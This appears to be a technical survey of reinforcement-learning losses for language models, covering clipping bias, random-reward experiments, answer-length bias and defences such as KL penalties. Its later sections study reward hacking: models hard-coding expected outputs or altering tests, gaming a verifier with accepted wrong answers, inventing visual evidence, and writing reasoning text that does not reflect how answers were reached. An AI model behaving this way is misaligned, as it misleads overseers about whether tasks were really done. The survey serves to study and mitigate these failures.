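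| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | squared error | whole answer | regular resets of $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | – |

All four systems that use importance ratios apply them to single tokens and take steps to reduce or correct the mismatch between engines. MiniMax keeps tokens with large ratios at a capped weight, DeepSeek clips them only in the direction of the update, and Upstage drops them. Khatri and colleagues compared capping with clipping, but not with Upstage's two-sided mask. MiniMax and ScaleRL omit the KL penalty, while DeepSeek adjusts its strength by subject.

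Agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers borrow from one another. ScaleRL uses CISPO and the FP32 output layer, both taken from MiniMax, and Upstage adopted its mask from another developer's report. Most reports also describe one successful run with many changes made at once. Readers would seldom learn of failed runs that used the same measures. The GSPO failures that Khatri and colleagues describe are a rare exception.

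Developers of the strongest closed models disclose even less. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no details of how it trained its o1 models and used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. The methods behind some of the largest runs are therefore unknown, including whether they use a token-level surrogate.

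## Tests with random rewards and with answer length

Large training runs change many things at once, so they seldom isolate the effect of the loss. A more direct test is to look for behaviour that the reward does not encourage. If the rewards are random, a consistent change in the model must have a cause other than the reward. The same is true if answers keep getting longer after longer answers have stopped receiving higher rewards.

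### Why random rewards should have no average effect

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. The advantage $A$ then does not depend on the answer, and its average is zero because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The expected on-policy gradient is therefore zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

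Random rewards don't help a model even when it is usually right, because most of the rewarded answers and most of the penalised answers would be correct, and the two effects cancel.

In off-policy training, the token ratio $r_t$ is also independent of the coin toss, provided the software uses each answer for only one update. The expected gradient of the unclipped surrogate is therefore still zero. This holds even with stale weights, mismatched engines, capped ratios and division by answer length, because none of them depends on the reward.

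Clipping does depend on the reward, through the sign of the advantage. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, derived what remains. Write $m$ for the average of $\max(A,0)$, which is about 0.48 for groups of 16. Averaged over the coin tosses, the gradient for a token is

$$\begin{cases}+m\,\nabla_\theta r_t&\text{if }r_t<1-\varepsilon\\0&\text{if }1-\varepsilon\le r_t\le1+\varepsilon\\-m\,\nabla_\theta r_t&\text{if }r_t>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

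When a token's probability ratio is above the upper limit, clipping removes the gradient if the advantage is positive but keeps it if the advantage is negative, so the token's probability can only be pushed down. On average, clipping therefore moves tokens' ratios back toward the allowed range once other updates have pushed them past a limit.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token sampled at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it up. A token sampled at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either, so clipping can push it up or down. The downward push is at least 1.5 times as strong as the upward one, because the gradient of a ratio is proportional to the ratio. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. However,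 the token at 0.85 gets no push unless its probability first falls below 0.68, so the size of the effect depends on how often tokens cross their limits.

Although the updates average to zero, each one is random and nonzero, so accuracy can rise or fall during a single run.

### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO for 300 steps, with eight updates per batch and no KL penalty. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it scored 49.4 per cent before training.

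| Answers that earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answers matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward tests the clipping derivation, because the other rewards depend on what the model wrote and so have nonzero expected gradients even without clipping. Shao and colleagues suggest that rewarding wrong answers still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, because many of those answers were close to the right ones.

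Random rewards also worked when the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, although the speed varied. At 0.001, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward, and the other groups contribute nothing to the update.

The gains in the first table depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. Random rewards mostly left Llama and OLMo models unchanged or made them worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after 100 steps. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewards based on correctness. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the rewards not based on correctness changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

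Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping caused the gains by removing it in three ways. One was to delete it from the loss. The other two each changed a different batch size so that each batch had only one update and no ratio could reach a clipping limit. Averaged over several random seeds, runs without clipping showed no meaningful improvement with any of the three methods, while runs with clipping improved consistently.

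This is fairly good evidence for the clipping explanation, but it has two weaknesses. With clipping deleted from the loss, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The runs with one update per batch were steadier, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change. The original paper left the exact mechanism open, but the revised abstract of February 2026 presents clipping bias as the explanation.

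### The same experiment with the opposite result

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the random-reward experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings, but with different training software and its default prompt. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Without clipping, a Llama-8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

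Clipping never affected more than 0.2 per cent of tokens in the Qwen runs. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the surrogate is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The ratio alone does not support that conclusion. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to zero, but the clipping correction has a nonzero average. Over many answers, the noise grows with the square root of the number of answers, while a steady bias grows in direct proportion to that number. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore overtake it after about 300 answers, far fewer than a training run uses. The true bias may be much smaller, so the calculation shows only that the bias could overtake the noise without exceeding the bound.

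Changes in entropy do not explain the gains either. In the Qwen runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder training problems, one model became more certain without becoming more accurate. Chen and colleagues also prove that random rewards can change entropy without clipping, through an effect proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible tokens, this effect lowers entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824, and raises it if the probability is higher.

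Their own explanation is that strong models lose less when the rewards are random. If $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, random rewards remove on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

from the total advantage of the correct answers, before any division by the standard deviation. This loss is small when nearly all the answers are correct. But it exactly equals the total advantage that those answers would have received with true rewards. What remains is therefore zero on average, however strong the model is. The argument explains why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it should rise.

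### What the base model could already do

Much of the gain may come from a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt, and the default prompt makes it look much weaker than it is. The next table combines results from Shao and colleagues with one from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who tested the model with no template around the question.

| Condition | MATH-500 accuracy |
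|---|---:|
| Default prompt, no training | 49.4 |
| Answer forced to begin by choosing Python, no training | 64.4 |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text, no training | 68.8 |
| No template, no training | 69.0 |
| Default prompt, trained on random rewards | 70.8 |
| Default prompt, trained on correct rewards | 78.5 |

Training with random rewards brought the model to almost the same accuracy as removing the prompt template, so it may have done little more than undo the effect of a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several studies, arguing that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat prompting, which requires no training. Training with correct rewards did give higher accuracy than every prompt in the table.

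This explanation does not account for why random updates would help the model. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of its answers contained such code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent.

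Forcing the model to begin with Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without training, which is good evidence that the habit matters. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, so a loss that strengthens existing habits would help one model and harm the other. When Shao and colleagues rewarded chosen wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, so code is not the only habit involved.

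Another possibility is that the model had seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model did so for any problem.

Wu and colleagues then trained on randomly generated arithmetic that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step calculations, and these gradually disappeared on ten-step ones. This shows that random rewards do not improve mathematical ability in general. It does not show whether the gains from random rewards come from memorised answers or from habits such as writing code or following a format, because long arithmetic may also leave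 less room for those habits to help.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside models. During training on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct answers to MATH-500 problems, while its predictions of the full text got worse. In Llama and OLMo, predictions of both the answers and the full text got worse. Yan and colleagues traced the effect in Qwen mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons there.

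These interventions show that the layers affect the answers, but whether the effect counts as memory depends partly on how leaked problems are defined. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a better habit could also cause that change. They also report that MinervaMath, another maths test, had one of the largest gains from uninformative rewards. Yet Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only 0.37 per cent of MinervaMath problems when given the first 60 per cent of each problem. Memorised problems are therefore unlikely to explain all the gains, although a model could remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

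The clipping derivation is sound, but accuracy on these models is a poor measure of the bias it predicts. Many small changes in behaviour raise Qwen's score, so a gain is not enough to identify its cause. A better test would average the updates over many sets of random rewards, with and without clipping, and check whether the averages point in the predicted direction.

### Growing length in GRPO

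The bias from dividing by answer length averages to zero when rewards are random, so tests with random rewards cannot detect it. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested for it with real rewards instead. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation.

Answers grew longer with both losses as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth largely stopped. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on five maths tests substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Liu, Chen and colleagues report these comparisons as curves, and found the same difference in length on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra maths pretraining.

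Wrong answers can be long even when the loss is not faulty, because the problems a model still gets wrong as it improves are the hardest ones, and these tend to need the longest answers. The comparison largely avoids this problem because the two models had similar accuracy. However, Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of standard deviation made little difference to performance, so the division by length is the more likely cause.

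GRPO's effect on average answer length depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model writes answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens equally often, is equally accurate at both lengths, and has a separate adjustable score for each combination of length and correctness. A small GRPO step makes long answers more common if the model is right 20 per cent of the time, and less common by the same amount if it is right 80 per cent of the time. Without the division by length, the step doesn't change the share of long answers in either case. GRPO should therefore tend to lengthen answers early in training, when most are wrong, and shorten them later.

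### Shrinking length in GSPO

GSPO also divides by length, and Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that GSPO can make answers too short. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, with GRPO and GSPO under otherwise identical settings. Answers grew longer with GRPO and became much shorter with GSPO.

Both losses divide by length, so the division alone cannot explain the difference. Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute it to clipping. GSPO drops whole answers, and their clipping limits, 0.002 below 1 and 0.0025 above it, were stricter for bad answers than for good ones. GSPO would then drop more bad answers, leaving mostly good ones, and among good answers the division by length favours short ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues did not vary the limits to test this explanation.

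The LUSPO method multiplies each answer's GSPO loss by the answer's length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. The table gives the average length of answers to validation problems and the average accuracy on maths tests. The accuracy average covers four tests for the smaller model but only AIME 2024 and 2025 for the larger one.

| Model | Loss | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | GSPO | 2,611 | 37.3 |
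| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | LUSPO | 3,940 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | GSPO | 6,757 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | LUSPO | 11,014 | 80.0 |

Removing the same division shortened wrong answers in one study and lengthened answers overall in the other. These results are compatible because the direction of the bias depends on the balance between right and wrong answers. The larger model in the second study already solved about 60 per cent of AIME problems before training, so the division should have shortened its answers. But because this explanation can account for both longer and shorter answers, it needs stronger evidence than either result alone, and neither study varied the success rate while keeping everything else fixed.

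### How much of the growth is useful

The training problems can affect answer length as much as the loss does. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model with GSPO on a general set of science and reasoning problems, its answers became much shorter. When they added harder maths problems, its answers grew longer under the same loss. The reward in these runs also penalised answers close to the length limit, so it affected length directly. A learned reward model that gives long answers higher scores would also make answers longer, independently of the loss.

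The growth in answer length that remained under Dr. GRPO is the best available sign that longer reasoning was useful. When training is close to on-policy, the Dr. GRPO loss nearly follows the gradient of the expected reward, so it should favour longer answers mainly when they are more often correct. Some of the growth could still be a side effect, since an update that reinforces useful behaviour may also reinforce wordiness. For instance, Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, reconsidered its reasoning more often than the base model did, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate.

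The extra length under GRPO brought no clear benefit in the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs. Under LUSPO, answers were 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as under GSPO and more accurate, which suggests that GSPO had suppressed useful reasoning. However, LUSPO also gives long answers their full weight in the update, which could help the model learn from hard problems even if the added length did not improve accuracy itself.

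None of these experiments can separate the growth in answer length caused by the loss from the growth caused by useful reasoning. That would require training one model with the division by answer length and one without it, on the same problems, then testing both at several fixed length limits. If the model with longer answers keeps its accuracy under a tight limit, most of its extra tokens were unnecessary.

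## Studies of reward hacking and of the reasoning text

When answers grow longer without earning more reward, the loss is a likely cause. In reward hacking, the unwanted behaviour does earn more reward, so correcting the loss cannot remove it. A surrogate that follows the gradient of the expected reward favours whatever the reward function rewards, including behaviour it rewards by mistake, and may do so sooner than a biased surrogate would. A surrogate that departs from the gradient adds unintended pressures, such as GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers, and these may happen to help or hinder a particular hack.

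### An exact gradient on a flawed reward

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with exact gradients. Their verifier, the program that grades the answers, accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which count as hacks. The expected reward is therefore $J=J_C+J_H$, where $J_C$ is the probability of a correct answer and $J_H$ is the probability of a hack. If the weights follow the gradient of $J$ in very small steps, the rates of change are

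$$\dot J=\|\nabla J\|^2\ge0,\qquad \dot J_C=\|\nabla J_C\|^2+\nabla J_C\cdot\nabla J_H$$

The reward can never fall. Correctness falls when the changes that favour hacks work strongly enough against correct answers.

Suppose a model answers one problem correctly with probability 0.1, hacks it with probability 0.6 and writes a rejected answer with probability 0.3, and has a separate adjustable score for each outcome. An exact gradient step of small size $\eta$ changes the three probabilities by $-0.0018\eta$, $+0.0792\eta$ and $-0.0774\eta$. The correct answer becomes rarer even though it earns full reward, because the hack is already more common and so its score rises more. When Moya and colleagues trained with GRPO, the verifier's acceptance rate rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

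Training on one problem also affects the model's answers to others, because they share weights. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplications. With only 100 possible answers, they could compute the gradient exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right product and one wrong answer, the hack. Hacks made up 12.8 per cent of accepted answers before reinforcement learning. Afterwards they made up 2.5 per cent if the hack was different for each problem, and 16.0 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points, if it was the same for all of them. Training on a problem where the verifier accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other problems too, while training on a problem where the verifier rejects it makes it less likely.

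The learning rate mattered even more. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, three learning rates brought the verifier's reward close to its maximum. The share of hacks ended near its starting level with the smallest of these, but with a rate three times as large it ended an average of 60 points higher, and it rose in all ten runs. Runs that use exact gradients of the same reward can therefore end with very different amounts of hacking.

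### Experiments that vary the loss and measure hacking

No published experiment appears to have varied staleness or the importance ratio in this kind of training and measured hacking directly. The idea that a more accurate surrogate speeds up hacking is therefore an inference from the argument above and from experiments on related questions.

The closest of these studies is *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares three algorithms for training vision-language models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. In a stress test, the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, and a larger model judged which answers were hacks. With GRPO, 48 to 53 per cent of answers were hacks, depending on the model's size. With RLOO (REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline), 67 to 68 per cent were. With DAPO,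 the share fell from 67.2 per cent with 2 billion parameters to 45.5 per cent with 8 billion.

RLOO, the least biased of the three losses, led to the most hacking. Its on-policy update follows the gradient of the expected reward. RLOO also raised the reward fastest in the smallest model. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards. In a group of 16 answers with eight refusals, RLOO gives each refusal an advantage of 3.2 and GRPO gives it 1. An optimiser such as AdamW would cancel most of a constant difference in scale, but some of RLOO's effect may still come from larger steps rather than a more accurate direction, so the result is consistent with the inference but does not establish it.

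Work on direct alignment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Direct alignment methods, such as DPO, train a model on a fixed set of human comparisons without a separate reward model, but they also suffer from over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps improving while real quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this with three different losses. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributed much of it to the difference between the fixed data and the model's own answers, and reduced it with importance weights.

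A better correction therefore reduced hacking in that setting. But in direct alignment the model's own probabilities define the reward, so changing the loss can also change what counts as a high reward. The importance ratio does not affect the reward when it comes from a separate verifier, so the result may not carry over to that case.

### DPPO with learned reward models

Qi and colleagues tested DPPO, their method for limiting divergence, on a learned reward as well as on maths problems. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, predicts which answers people would prefer. DPPO raised the reward score faster and further than GRPO did for both models they trained. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they also report win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. The win rates below adjust for answer length.

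| Model | Reward at step 150 | Reward at step 450 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | – | 59.4 |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 45.2 | 77.1 |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 70.3 | 80.9 |

Neither the reward nor the AlpacaEval score rules out reward hacking. Training optimises the reward, so a better optimiser should raise it whether or not the answers improve. AlpacaEval is more independent, and the gain in its score suggests that many answers did improve. However, its judge is also a language model and may share some of the reward model's errors.

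Qi and colleagues report AlpacaEval scores at step 150 because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which they interpret as reward hacking. GRPO's reward at step 450 was still below DPPO's at step 150. If hacking depends mainly on how far training has raised the reward, DPPO would reach it in less than a third of the steps GRPO needs. Testing this would require AlpacaEval scores from the later checkpoints, so that the two methods could be compared at equal reward.

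### Hacking rates in programming

Programming tasks make hacking easier to measure, because a researcher can leave a known loophole in the grading and count the answers that use it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did this in *SimHack*, with 325 training runs of Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on LeetCode problems. They recorded the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

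Hacks did not necessarily become dominant sooner in models that hacked more often before training. For the same starting model, the timing depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers sampled per problem. Sampling more answers or arranging the problems from easy to hard made hacks dominant earlier. A better order of the same problems let training continue 96.6 per cent longer before hacks became dominant.

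More answers per problem make the gradient less noisy, so this result could mean that better optimisation speeds up hacking. An equally plausible explanation is that larger groups are more likely to contain a hack, which can only be rewarded if it appears. If 1 per cent of answers are hacks, a group of 16 has a 15 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance.

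*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs hard-coded the expected outputs or altered the tests, and how often programs passed tests held back from training. It used GPT-4 to classify the gaming. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Gaming | Passed held-out tests |
|---|---:|---:|
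| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| PPO with an auditor | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The auditor is a classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and lowers the reward for answers that look like exploits. It gave the best result on both measures by changing the reward, with PPO still as the policy optimiser. Gaming was still nearly five times as frequent as before reinforcement learning.

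Hacking can also carry over to new tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on one task and tested them on others. On LeetCode problems, it found cheating in 14 per cent of the programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, and in 10 per cent of those from two other models. These rates are not comparable with those of Beigi and colleagues, because the tasks and definitions differ.

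### Limits on policy change as a defence

PPO and DPPO limit how far the policy moves from the rollout policy, but the rollout policy is updated with each new batch, so these limits slow a hack without stopping it. For example, a hack that becomes 2 per cent more likely with every batch stays well within the usual clipping limits and is about seven times as likely after 100 batches.

A KL penalty towards the starting model is a different kind of limit because the reference stays fixed. Under a penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy assigns each answer the starting model's probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

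With 0/1 rewards, every accepted answer gets the same multiplier, whether it is right or a hack. Suppose the starting model is right 10 per cent of the time and hacks 5 per cent of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy is right 38 per cent of the time and hacks 19 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, it is right 67 per cent of the time and hacks 33 per cent. Hacks are one third of accepted answers in all three cases, so a stronger penalty (a larger $\beta$) reduces hacks only by reducing correct answers in the same proportion.

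In a multiplication task, Li and colleagues found that a KL penalty returned the share of hacks to its starting level but lowered accuracy. In programming experiments by Beigi and colleagues, the penalty removed about 25 per cent of the increase in gaming but 42 per cent of the gain on held-out tests. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that no rule using only the policy and the verifier can guarantee that hacks become rarer without also making correct answers rarer. Distinguishing hacks from correct answers requires other information, such as people's checks of some accepted answers.

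The penalty can fail abruptly when the reward is a graded score. Suppose a judge gives 0 to ordinary answers and 1 to a kind of bad answer that the starting model writes once in 1,000 times. The best policy writes it 0.3 per cent of the time at $\beta=1$, 13 per cent at $\beta=0.2$ and 96 per cent at $\beta=0.1$. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) prove that correcting a judge with labels on the starting model's ordinary answers can fail because those answers rarely include the ones the judge overrates. In their tests on clinical notes and flattery, labelling answers that an optimised model would be more likely to write reduced hacking, but labelling ordinary answers did not.

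Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Shah and colleagues mention this as a way to close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. If the policy had already learned a hack, the new reference model would have it too, and the KL penalty would then help to preserve it.

### Telling hacking from numerical collapse

Hacking and numerical collapse can both ruin a model, but they usually affect three measurements differently.

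| Measurement | Numerical collapse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | falls | rises or stays high |
| Independent measure of quality | falls with the reward | stalls, falls or rises too little |
| Mismatch between engines | usually grows | need not change |

*GAC* (2026) shows the first pattern. It compared GRPO training on fresh data with training on data 8, 16 and 32 updates old. Training on fresh data was stable, but the other three runs collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130 respectively. Their training reward and validation accuracy fell together and did not recover. In Qi and colleagues' stability test, the mismatch between the engines also grew as training collapsed.

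Yao and colleagues clearly show the second pattern. When they trained a small model with a reward that favoured refusals, the reward rose steadily while a stronger judge's rating of the answers fell. On questions about charts, training with a reward for format alone multiplied the measured reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. To separate new hacks from old weaknesses, they compared each answer with one from the model before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacks were more common among answers whose reward had risen than among answers in general, which suggests that training had created some of them.

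Researchers need an independent measure of hacking because they cannot identify hacks from the training logs. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are hacks. The same verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model, gradients and logs are also the same.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing with human judgments not used in training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how researchers can also use a much larger "gold" reward model in place of people. The tested answers should come from the current policy, and there must be enough of them to find rare hacks. If 1 per cent of accepted answers are hacks, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

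The table has exceptions. Quality can rise during hacking, as it did when PPO raised both gaming and success on held-out tests. Training reward can fall during hacking if the reward penalizes detected hacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which a judge examined answers that had passed their tests and set the correctness score to zero if it found a hack. In such a run, a sudden increase in detected hacks would lower the reward even without a numerical fault.

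The mismatch can also mislead. It is visible only when the two engines are compared, as in the VeXact study, and a hack made of unusual text might increase it, since rare tokens have the most volatile ratios. Restarting from a checkpoint before the decline, with fresh data and matched engines, is one way to settle an unclear case. A numerical collapse should then disappear or come later, while hacking should continue.

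### Value models and discounting

With PPO's second network, the value model $V$, tokens in the same answer can get different credit. *COPC* (2026) describes how PPO builds each token's advantage from the differences between the network's successive predictions of the reward:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\Big(r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\Big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at position $t$, which is zero until the last token, and $V$ is zero once the answer has ended. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls the weight of later predictions.

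If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the value model's predictions at later positions cancel and the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$. The value model then acts as a baseline for each position. This baseline depends only on the text before the token, so the on-policy gradient is exact even if the predictions are poor.

If $\lambda$ is 0 and $\gamma$ is 1, a token's advantage before the end of the answer is the change in predicted reward. An arithmetic slip that lowers the predicted chance of success from 0.7 to 0.2 gets an advantage of $-0.5$, and it doesn't lower the advantages of the sound steps before it. But the gradient is exact only if the predictions are. If the value model predicts too high a reward after confident phrases, those phrases get more credit than the final reward justifies. The value model may correct this error because it keeps learning from actual rewards, whereas a fixed reward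 model cannot.

Discounting changes the objective. With $\gamma=0.999$, a reward of 1 at the end of an answer is worth 0.37 at the first token if the answer is 1,000 tokens long, and 0.007 if it is 5,000 tokens long. This favours short answers even if long ones are more often right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 for language models, which avoids the problem.

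### Process rewards

A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write the resulting objective for an answer with $K$ steps as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k\Big]$$

where $R_k$ is the score of step $k$. This generally differs from the expected sequence-level reward. Suppose each plausible step earns 0.1 and a right final answer earns 1. A right answer in 10 steps earns 2, while a wrong answer padded to 40 plausible steps earns 4. An exact gradient of this objective would teach the model to pad.

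Potential-based shaping avoids this by paying for changes in a score instead of the score itself. Let $\Phi(s)$ be any function of the text so far, such as an estimate of the chance of success, with $\Phi=0$ once the answer has ended. Each step earns $\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)$ in addition to the final reward. The intermediate terms cancel, so the total bonus is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=-\Phi(x)$$

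which is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the estimates are 0.3 for the prompt, then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, and finally 0, the bonuses are $+0.2$, $-0.1$, $+0.4$ and $-0.8$. They add up to $-0.3$, and padding the answer would not change the total. The expected sequence-level reward is therefore the same as before, up to a constant.

The benefit depends on how the training software assigns credit. If it adds all the bonuses into one score per answer, subtracting the group mean removes them. If it credits each token only with the rewards that come after it, the token's total is $R-\Phi(s_t)$, so $\Phi$ works as a baseline and reduces noise. Leaving the final estimate in place instead of setting it to zero changes the objective, because the process model's score for the finished answer becomes part of the reward.

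Yao and colleagues show how a model can exploit an added score for reasoning. When they rewarded their smallest model for matching a reference answer, it hacked the reward in 25.5 per cent of answers to clear questions and 30.6 per cent of answers to ambiguous ones. They then added a bonus for visual evidence, checked largely by keywords, and penalties for invented details. Hacks rose to 27.7 and 36.7 per cent, as the model collected the bonus by mentioning objects without real support from the image. Like a sum of step scores, this bonus adds a flawed score for the reasoning to the score for the answer. On questions about charts, using a stronger model to judge the meaning of the evidence reduced hacking.

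Process rewards also inherit the weaknesses of their labels. Yang and colleagues describe two common sources of labels: human judgments of each step, and automatic estimates based on how often the model reaches the right answer after a step. The automatic estimates measure whether a step helps earn the final reward, not whether it is valid, so a false step can score highly if the model usually recovers from it.

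### Flawed reasoning that earns a reward

When each response gets a single score, every token of its reasoning gets the same advantage as the final answer. Suppose a model is asked for the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5. Half of its responses use sound reasoning and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half rely on a false pattern and are right 40 per cent of the time. The mean reward is 0.65, so each token of a false-pattern response gets an advantage of $+0.35$ if the answer is right and $-0.65$ if it is wrong. The average is $-0.25$, so over many samples training makes the false pattern rarer.

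The result can reverse on a harder problem. Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 5 per cent of the time because the calculation is long, while guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the answers are guesses, the mean reward is 0.065. Guesses then have an average advantage of $+0.135$ and sound reasoning has $-0.015$, so an exact gradient favours guessing. A perfect value model would also favour it, because a guess is more likely to earn the reward. On average, training reinforces flawed reasoning when it earns more reward than the alternatives the model currently writes.

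Outcome rewards can also fail to check the reasoning that a task was meant to require. Moya and colleagues cite work by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained by reinforcement learning often skipped the rule and listed each example's label, because the verifier checked only the labels. In one chart example from Yao and colleagues, the trained model gave the right answer but invented the visual evidence for it.

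Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, whether or not the argument is valid. A model could guess and then write a valid proof, or follow an invalid argument and report it accurately. The outcome reward is the same in both cases if the final answers are right. Training on the final output alone can therefore also change how much the text reveals about the model's actual reasoning.

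The evidence on faithfulness is suggestive but indirect. The survey by Pan and colleagues cites studies in which reasoning texts contained inconsistencies and factual errors, and others in which models failed to act on knowledge they were shown to have. These faults in text or behaviour need not come from reinforcement learning. In a related case, Qwen included Python code in its maths answers more often after training with random rewards, so more of its text described computation by a program, although no program ran.

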